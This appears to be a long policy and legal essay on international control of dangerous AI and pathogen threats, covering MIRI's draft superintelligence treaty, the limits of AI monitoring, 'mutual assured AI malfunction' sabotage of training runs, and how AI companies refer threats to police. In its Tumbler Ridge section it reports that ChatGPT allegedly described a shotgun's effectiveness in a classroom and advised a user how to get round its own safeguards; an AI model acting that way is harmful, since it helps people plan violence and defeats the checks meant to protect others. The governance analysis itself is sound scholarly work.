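Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* argues that governments have enough in common to make such a body worthwhile. Hardly anyone wants an AI system to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build. If inspectors could confirm that every large developer took some basic precautions, each would have less reason to drop its own to keep up with the others. He also thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear technology. The most advanced chips depend heavily on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and one supplier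 of chip-making machines, ASML in the Netherlands, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons.

The comparison is weaker on politics. Wasil notes that governments created the nuclear agency after the Second World War had shown what an atomic bomb could do. In 2024, experts still disagreed about whether and when advanced AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Brundage's argument from Iran

Brundage favours an "IAEA for AI" but cites Iran to argue that access and credible monitoring would not prevent crises. The IAEA had a good deal of both, he writes, and almost nobody doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet Israel and the United States still bombed the country. Even if an agency can establish what a government is doing, it cannot settle what others should do when that government believes breaking the rules will make it safer.

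He adds that inspectors may miss the most important fact, which he calls the "last mile" problem. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, but find it much harder to tell whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb. AI inspectors could probably keep track of the world's ten largest data centres, but not the largest thousand. They might also miss that a company had turned off a safety feature because it slowed the work.

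International enforcement may also be too slow for AI. Referring Iran to the Security Council took well over a year. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time to negotiate if Iran broke the limits. Brundage thinks it possible, though far from certain, that a dangerous change in an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds.

The Iranian case is good evidence that monitoring is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence that it does not help, because a crisis that inspections prevent leaves little trace. Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. That deal combined inspections with agreed limits and sanctions relief, so an AI agency would probably need both inspectors and rules that the main powers had reasons to keep. He hopes that trusted AI systems could one day do some of the close monitoring,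 but thinks nobody yet knows which risks they could cover.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. By superintelligence it means AI much more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting development of more powerful general AI, possibly for decades, while leaving people free to use existing models.

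The draft sets limits on the number of computing operations a developer may use in training:

- Up to 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine.
- Further training of an existing model is banned above 10²³.

These limits are low enough that nobody could train another general model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it.

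The treaty's members would also have to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would take roughly two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A developer could not secretly complete a very large training run on so few chips in any useful time.

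Better training methods could undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 27 times as many today. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. This restriction is probably the hardest to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it unnoticed.

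No training run in the monitored range could begin until American and Chinese inspectors were both present and had approved it in writing. A member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site elsewhere. If the treaty's governing council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. A member accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is far quicker than formal consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention.

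If A had joined this treaty, the engineer could send her evidence to the treaty's technical staff in confidence or anonymously. Other members would have to offer her asylum, and A would break the treaty if it punished her.

In 2025, MIRI's researchers believed their plan would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. They also accepted that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

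### Whether the draft recreates the veto

The treaty would be governed by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. They would have to agree on every active decision, including each challenge inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft therefore recreates the veto for the places where a dangerous system is most likely to appear, since the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues take from the UN panel.

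When a veto blocks the Security Council from acting, the activity that worries some of its members continues. Under the draft, disagreement would instead keep a declared large training run from starting, because both countries' inspectors would have to approve it first. The head of the technical staff could also tighten the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

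The veto would do the most damage in the search for secret projects, the subject of a warning like the engineer's. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for challenge inspections, deals with this better. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. But no member asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether the rule would hold against a great power.

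If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leading researchers, proposes another design, a council with 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto, and a majority of the council could approve a challenge inspection. An accused great power could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but this would break the treaty and look like an admission of guilt, whereas a veto would be lawful. However, the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them both.

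Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because no agreement could work without these two countries and two governments can change the rules faster than many. If one blocked an inspection, the other could still use its own intelligence services and would receive everything the technical staff learned. As a last resort, the draft would let a member sabotage or attack a project without the council's prior approval. This weakens the veto, but it brings back the danger of war between nuclear powers that the treaty is meant to reduce.

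The draft would be most useful against a smaller country or a private company that both the United States and China wanted to stop. Resolution 1540, which is aimed at private groups, is similar in this respect.

MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the two governments could begin with much smaller commitments. They might promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on essential services, open a secure channel between senior officials, and tell each other about large training runs in advance. The secure channel alone could carry an urgent warning, without either country having to accept inspectors first.

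### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety called the Manchester Compact. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the compact. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

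The Compact has no agreed text, so it does not yet bind any state. If the G20 adopted the four aims as they stand, governments would promise to achieve them at home. The G20 works by consensus and normally issues political declarations, so a country that broke its promise would face criticism but no legal penalty. The proposal does not specify who would choose the independent experts, whether they could enter a data centre against a government's wishes, or whether governments would have to share incident reports with one another. The sharing of incident reports would matter a great deal to D.

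Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable as obstacles.

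The Compact could still help where A is willing to act but has no rules for doing so. It could encourage A to require incident reports and give outside experts access, so D might learn of a danger sooner. It would add little in the engineer's case, where A's government supports the project.

### Objections about power

A body with enough power to stop a dangerous AI project could also abuse that power. The MIRI draft would have governments track chips, interview researchers and monitor where some of them work. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse such measures, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. They also recommend narrow powers, shared control and openness as safeguards.

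Their reply will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Readers who doubt that will see a large increase in surveillance for little benefit. The draft's council is also a weak example of shared control, since two governments would run it and could choose which others to consult. The 15-member council would spread power more widely, but the two essential members would be less likely to join.

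Other countries may object that the treaty would lock in the current ranking of states, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Under the draft, they would receive security and access to computing for permitted uses in return. That may not satisfy the many governments that said in the UN consultations that building their own capacity was their first priority.

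International rules might also entrench the leading companies. Large developers can afford lawyers, audits and resident inspectors more easily than new competitors can. They also employ many of the experts whose advice an agency would need, and may steer the rules in their favour. Regulators can reduce both risks. SB 53 spares smaller developers by applying only to very large models. The UN requires members of its panel to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same organisation.

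The MIRI draft would entrench companies in a different way. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Their owners could keep selling access, while nobody could train a new rival of the same size. But many of these models are free to download, so newcomers could build businesses on them, and the leading companies would be unable to sell the more powerful models they had hoped to release next. Entrenchment is a stronger worry under a licensing system that lets development continue, because established companies could keep growing while newcomers struggled to meet the rules.

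## What states may do when no international body acts

If A's government will not arrest the man with the pathogen or halt the engineer's employer, and a permanent member protects A at the Security Council, country D has only the powers that international law gives individual states. These range from a protest note to armed force, and the legal conditions are harder to meet for stronger measures.

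### Protests, sanctions and trade controls

D can take unfriendly measures against A without anyone's permission, provided they break no treaty. It can condemn A in public, expel A's diplomats, end aid or stop its own companies from selling laboratory equipment to A. Lawyers call such measures retorsion. D does not have to show that A has broken the law, so it can use them against an AI project that no treaty forbids.

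States can take these measures quickly. After a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, Britain and more than 20 other countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats within a month. But Russia denied responsibility and never handed over the suspects.

Economic pressure depends on what A needs from D. The United States was able to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 because American companies design the leading chips. A small country would have much less to withhold. Even strong sanctions usually take months or years to change a government's policy, which is too slow if the man in A is nearly ready.

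### Countermeasures

If A has broken the law, D can go further and take a countermeasure, which means temporarily breaking a promise of its own. For example, D could close its airports to A's airlines despite an aviation agreement. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the usual rules for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law.

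Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the responsible state to comply with its obligations, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights straight away. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and end when the responsible state complies. They may not involve the threat or use of force.

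In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States prepared to bar some French flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators decided that France had broken the two countries' aviation agreement and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

A countermeasure must respond to a wrong by A itself. A's failure to stop the man's plot may breach the Biological Weapons Convention or Resolution 1540, even though the plot is not A's act. D has a weaker case over AI, where it would have to rely on states' general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used against other states' rights. The International Court of Justice stated that duty in 1949, but nobody has settled whether training a dangerous model breaches it.

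Britain and several other governments hold that countermeasures can include cyber operations. D could perhaps interrupt A's training run remotely if the operation stayed below the level of force. A temporary interruption would be easier to justify than wiping the model, which D could not reverse. D also risks being in breach itself if A turns out to have broken no rule.

### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even if A has done nothing wrong, so the plea fits an accidental danger better. Under the Commission's Article 25, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The state must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and it cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger.

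In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no government protested. The International Law Commission cites the case as an example of necessity. It is weaker support for attacking a building in another country, because the target was an abandoned ship at sea.

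The peril must also be more than a possibility. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, fearing damage to its water supply. The International Court of Justice rejected its plea of necessity in 1997, partly because the danger was too uncertain. But the Court accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. A plea based on AI would probably fail that test for now, since experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

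Necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, and most lawyers place the ban on aggression among them. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a Dutch-based professor of military law, writes that other governments may still sometimes tolerate an unlawful use of force if negotiation had almost no chance of success and the force was no greater than the emergency required. His possible examples include the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's Kosovo campaign in 1999. Such tolerance does not make the action lawful, and D could not count on it beforehand.

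### Consent and the *BBC China*

With A's consent, D's specialists can do almost anything A's own officials could lawfully do. In autumn 1994, Kazakhstan let an American team pack about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium held in a poorly protected factory and fly it to Tennessee. Consent must come from someone entitled to speak for the state, and A can limit or withdraw it.

Consent can also come from a shipowner, a port or the country whose flag a ship flies. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded a ship in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen said it had bought them, and the United States let the ship go because it had no legal ground to seize the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003.

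The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) has no treaty, headquarters or inspectors. More than 100 countries have endorsed its principles, though China and India have not. Countries that endorse them undertake to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, to search ships under their own flags, and to consider letting others board those ships. Some have agreed in advance to answer boarding requests quickly. Under a 2004 agreement with the United States, Liberia is taken to have consented to a boarding if it acknowledges the request and then does not answer within two hours.

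The best-known interdiction of this kind took place in October 2003. American and British intelligence services had learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, was carrying uranium centrifuge parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network to Libya. The German government asked the owner to divert the ship, the owner agreed, and officials in the Italian port of Taranto removed the containers. The operation required no Security Council vote or forced boarding.

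Libya gave up its weapons programmes that December. American officials presented the seizure as a success for the PSI, but others said it was a separate operation. Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure may have hastened its decision without causing it.

Country B could stop the man's equipment in the same way, if someone told it which shipment to open. The method also works for AI chips, which are shipped through ports and airports. It does little against a pathogen already growing in Country A, or against a trained model that someone can send over the internet.

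### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Only self-defence could let D use force in A without A's consent or the Council's authority. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and D must immediately report what it does to the Council. The wording seems to require an attack that has already begun. Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, and they take the test for this from the dispute over the steamer Caroline.

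In December 1837 the ship *Caroline* was carrying supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada. British forces crossed the river at night, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. One American died. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, he wrote, it could do nothing unreasonable or excessive.

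Read strictly, this leaves a state only a few hours or a day, according to a Law Gazette article on the 2026 war with Iran. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, defends a looser standard in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under it, a state may act in its "last window of opportunity" if the adversary has committed itself to attack and is able to do so. He argues that no state should have to suffer a first attack that it could have prevented, especially one with weapons of mass destruction. Gill replies that if the attack can be at some indefinite point in the future, self-defence becomes almost the same as preventive war.

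### When the territorial state is "unwilling or unable"

The man in A is a private person, which raises a second dispute. The United States holds that a victim state may use force against a non-state actor abroad if the territorial state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. It used this argument on 23 September 2014 to justify air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria. Britain supports the test, and Australia, Canada and Turkey used similar language about Syria in 2015. Brazil, Mexico and other governments have objected to stretching Article 51 this way.

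Deeks made the main scholarly case for the test in *Unwilling or Unable* (2012), while complaining that states had given it almost no content. In a later article with a co-author, *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, she reported that a growing number of states accepted it. Kevin Jon Heller objects in *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015) that supporters count any government that bombs a non-state group as accepting the test. He also points out in *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015) that Deeks herself had found no state clearly following it out of a sense of legal obligation. That matters because practice becomes customary law only if states believe the law requires or permits it.

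Corten (2016) concludes in *The ‘Unwilling or Unable’ Test* that states as a whole did not accept the test over Syria, and that most are probably not ready for such a radical change. Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope reach a similar view in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*. The test's opponents describe current law more accurately, because a few powerful states cannot change a rule for everyone. But a victim state that accepts the test might use force anyway and face little more than criticism.

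Even the test's supporters normally require an armed attack by the group. D would combine two disputed claims, that it may strike before an attack and that it may strike inside a state that is not attacking it.

### A laboratory and a data centre

D's case would be strongest if the man had a working pathogen, a written plan to release it within days and a government that refused to arrest him. A release that could kill thousands would be grave enough to count as an armed attack, at least for lawyers who accept that private groups can commit one. Under the *Caroline* test, D would still have to wait until the man was about to act. That moment may be impossible to see, because he could leave with the pathogen in his pocket. Under Schmitt's test, D could act earlier, but it would need strong evidence of the man's intention and ability.

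Force must also be necessary. If A's police would act on a warning, D must warn them first. D could skip the warning only if it had good reason to think that A would tip him off, and mere suspicion of A's government would not be enough.

Proportionality then limits the force to what is needed to stop the attack. Bombing a laboratory in a city could kill people nearby and might spread the pathogen. A small raid would do less damage, but D's soldiers would have to find the right room and get out. D might also attack the wrong site. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Khartoum, Sudan, because a soil sample had suggested a link to nerve gas production. Outside experts later cast serious doubt on the evidence.

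In the case of the data centre in A, D would have trouble showing that there was any attack to prevent. The engineer's employer is building a model and may sincerely hope it will be safe. The law of self-defence deals with attacks, and even a terrible accident is not an attack. The case would change if A's government planned to use the model to disable D's defences, but D would need evidence of both that plan and the model's abilities.

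Timing is also a problem, because developers may not know in advance when a model will become dangerous. If D waits for proof, several copies of the model may already exist, but if it acts sooner, it is bombing a data center based on a prediction. Schmitt's last window could close before anyone can show that his other two conditions hold.

Data centres also serve people who have nothing to do with the dangerous model. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. People there lost access to banking and food-delivery services. A strike also damaged a third centre, in Bahrain. According to Lawfare, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

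Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains when a data centre is a lawful target once a war has begun. Its current or planned use must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage. An attacker who is unsure must generally treat it as civilian. Past training of a military model there is not enough to make it a target. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy, but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before striking. These wartime rules do not cover whether D may start using force.

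### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. In a letter to the Security Council on 17 June, Israel said that it faced an imminent threat and had used "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. It also referred to an ongoing armed conflict. Just Security notes that Israel's letter did not expressly invoke self-defence or mention Article 51. The United States did both in its letter of 27 June, in which it claimed to be defending Israel as well as American interests and said that peaceful measures had run out.

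Galbraith (2025) explains in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that the American claim of self-defence depends largely on the Israeli one, since a state can join in another's self-defence only if that defence is lawful. At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or rejected their legality, as did Iran. There was also a precedent against Israel, since the Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor.

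*Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) calls Israel's strikes on Iran manifest violations of the UN Charter because Iran was neither attacking Israel nor about to. Gill adds that the campaign, which killed military leaders and nuclear scientists, was larger than slowing a nuclear programme required. Schmitt thinks a reasonable case can be made either way. He argues that a government that keeps threatening to destroy another should bear the risk that the other believes it. Israel also had little time if Iran could build a weapon in secret and hide it underground.

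Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany defend the strikes on a different ground in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. They agree that Israel had no right to use force to prevent a distant nuclear threat, but argue that Israel and Iran were already at war, through Iran's allies and the missile exchanges of 2024, so the June 2025 strikes were an escalation and needed no new armed attack to justify them. Lawfare's *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense* objects that allowing pauses of several months between attack and response blurs the line between self-defence and preventive war.

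The known facts support the critics. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran was not building a weapon and that it would need at least a year to fit one to a missile. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, two days after the first bombs fell. Israel reportedly had intelligence that Iran was preparing to test the assembly of a weapon. If Israel could prove this, its claim would be much stronger, though the planned talks would still count against it.

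### What the strikes achieved

President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. A leaked early, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. In July, the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran nuclear program set back one to two years*.

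Later estimates fell between these figures. Before the strikes, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, and that estimate had not changed by May 2026, after two months of a second war, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The three-to-six-month estimate was for any working bomb, while the longer pre-strike estimate was for a missile warhead.

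The strikes wrecked the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the loss of leading scientists may have set Iran back further than estimated. But Iran probably still has its highly enriched uranium, some of it in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The missiles that hit Isfahan were aimed only at the surface, reportedly for that reason.

The strikes also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency was "increasingly concerned" about the new plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors had still not seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The uranium was unchecked too, so the estimate of nine months to a year is less certain than the one it replaced. The attacks probably delayed Iran by about half a year, but other governments lost information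 they would need to judge what Iran did with that time.

Lawfare reports that the United States wrote to the Council again on 10 March 2026, calling its second campaign "necessary and proportionate" self-defence. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* rejected that reasoning.

### Acting on wrong intelligence

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that, unlike Iran's uranium, did not exist. Their main legal argument was that Iraq's breaches had revived the UN Security Council's 1990 authorisation of force, but they had won public support largely by describing the weapons as a present danger.

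American inspectors searched Iraq after the invasion and reported in 2004 that it had destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991 and abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. A commission appointed by President Bush concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The claim about mobile germ factories came from a defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned but American officials could not interview themselves before the war. Analysts had also treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, which made it almost impossible for Iraq to clear itself.

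More time for inspections would probably have exposed the mistake about Iraq's weapons. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, and many foreign intelligence services also suspected that it still had weapons, but UN inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002 and were checking the claims on the ground. The war killed well over 100,000 civilians in the years that followed.

A tip about a pathogen could go wrong in the same way, especially if several agencies repeated it and each repetition looked like confirmation. If D acted on a mistaken tip, it could lift an export ban within days but could not undo a bombing raid.

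### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think the great powers will attack one another's AI projects whether or not it is legal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

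Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state races to build superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. If the state loses control of the superintelligence, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals could secretly degrade a training run, attack the data centre through its computers or, as a last resort, bomb it. Because each power knows this, none should risk an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

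*Superintelligence Strategy* does not assume that deterrence between states with rival AI projects will remain stable by itself. It recommends that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. These steps should make an attack less likely to result from a misunderstanding, and less deadly if one happened.

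*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat could become more dangerous as defences improve. If developers made their projects very hard to sabotage or hack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be very unstable between nuclear powers. Other critics, including analysts at the research organisation RAND, dispute the nuclear comparison. A nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress, and there is no agreed line that the rival must not cross.

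Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered critics later in 2025, arguing that deterrence has never needed perfect information or exact red lines, and that the largest AI projects are difficult to hide from foreign spies. They also said the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to agree on ways to check each other's projects, which would make the arrangement safer.

The reply on red lines is fair, since nuclear powers have lived with some ambiguity for decades. The reply on information is weaker, because spies who find a data centre may still misjudge what is running in it. The strikes on Iran are also a discouraging precedent. Israel and the United States knew where the main plants were and controlled the air above them, yet they delayed the nuclear programme by only months and lost track of the uranium. An AI developer that expected an attack could keep copies of its model elsewhere,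 and copying a model is much easier than moving uranium.

MAIM is a prediction about what states will do, not a legal justification for it. Bombing a data centre in peacetime would be a use of force, and many lawyers think a cyberattack that physically wrecked its equipment would be too. The theory is also of little use to a country like D, which may have neither the spies to find a dangerous project nor the means to sabotage it.

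## How warnings from AI systems reach the authorities today

Country D may have no spies in A, but an AI company could already hold the evidence D needs. If the man with the pathogen asks a chatbot for help, his questions pass through the company's servers, and its software may flag them. It is then mostly up to the company's staff whether anyone outside finds out. American law, which applies to many of the leading developers, allows them to report a deadly threat to the authorities but does not require them to.

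### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual path for a warning. Software scans conversations for signs of prohibited use. Trained employees read the flagged ones in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Staff investigate a few cases more deeply, rating the risk against set criteria, and can consult behavioural experts. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

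The AI does nothing more after it raises the flag. This path exists only on a company's own service, so if the man in A downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, nobody would review his conversations.

OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In 2025 it wrote only that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, and even that angered many users, as Al-Sibai reported in the online magazine Futurism. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose which countries' police received them or how many led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including figures by country.

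At least one recent warning crossed a border. In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI told the FBI about his conversations with ChatGPT and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. Police allege that in these chats, which went on for two months, he talked about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking officers. Investigators believe he also looked up poisons and considered hiring a gunman, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito* (2026). He denies guilt. He was released in August after 54 days in custody, but must wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the man's questions without ChatGPT's answers. Experts interviewed for Diniz's *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026) also stressed that the whole conversation needs to be examined.

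The case is good evidence that a company can reach police in a country where it may have no contacts, if the FBI passes the warning on and the other government wants to help.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, killed eight people and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

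OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its software had flagged her messages about gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed them, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Staff discussed whether to alert the Canadian police but decided that the messages did not meet the company's test of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. They told nobody outside the company until after the shooting. OpenAI then discovered that she had got around the ban with a second account.

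The border does little to explain why OpenAI made no referral to the police. Canada has capable police and close ties with the United States, and its privacy law also allows companies to disclose personal information in an emergency. OpenAI seems to have had no direct contact in the Canadian police for such cases, which could have delayed a referral, but its staff never decided to make one. The border mattered more afterwards, when Canadian ministers wanted a different threshold for reporting users. They could summon the company's executives to Ottawa, but Canada had no law in force setting out when an American company had to report a user.

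OpenAI's decision not to refer the user to the police was a matter of judgement, and it may look worse now than it did at the time. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable" from what he had heard, though he had not seen the conversations. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the user how to get round its own safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026). If OpenAI's reviewers saw those exchanges in June 2025, their decision is much harder to defend. A referral might still not have prevented the attack, because the police would have needed legal grounds to act and the shooting was eight months away.

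### OpenAI's promises and Canada's bill

On 26 February 2026 OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) said the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before staff could refer the case. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June under the new criteria.

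O'Leary wrote that the change came "several months" before her letter, which puts it before the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that staff had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have caught this account in time.

OpenAI also made new commitments in the letter. It would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to flag violence, and refer users in distress to local help.

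The Canadian government introduced a digital safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. Under the text before Parliament, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. Companies would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying the police, which agencies they have notified, and how often. The bill would not require chatbot operators to notify the police, but the government could add measures by regulation, and the regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Fines could reach C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

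On 19 November, experts were still urging members of parliament to pass the bill, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026). The bill's crisis measure might well help a suicidal teenager, but it would be less useful against the man in country A, who would mainly learn that his questions had triggered an alarm.

### Permission to report and a duty to report

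The main American law on this subject, the Stored Communications Act, generally bars communications providers from giving customers' messages to the government. It makes an exception if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone with death or serious injury. Van Dort points out that no American law requires a provider to report such a threat. The exception covers disclosures only to federal, state or local bodies of the United States, because that is how the Act defines a governmental entity. This may be one reason OpenAI took its warning about a Brazilian to the FBI, though it is unsettled how far the Act applies to chatbots.

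Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned. If the service cannot tell which state that is, it must inform Europol or the authorities of the member state where it is established or has its legal representative. Few other laws specify who should receive a warning when the right authority is unclear. But the duty does not extend to informing authorities outside the EU, and a private conversation with a chatbot may not count as hosting.

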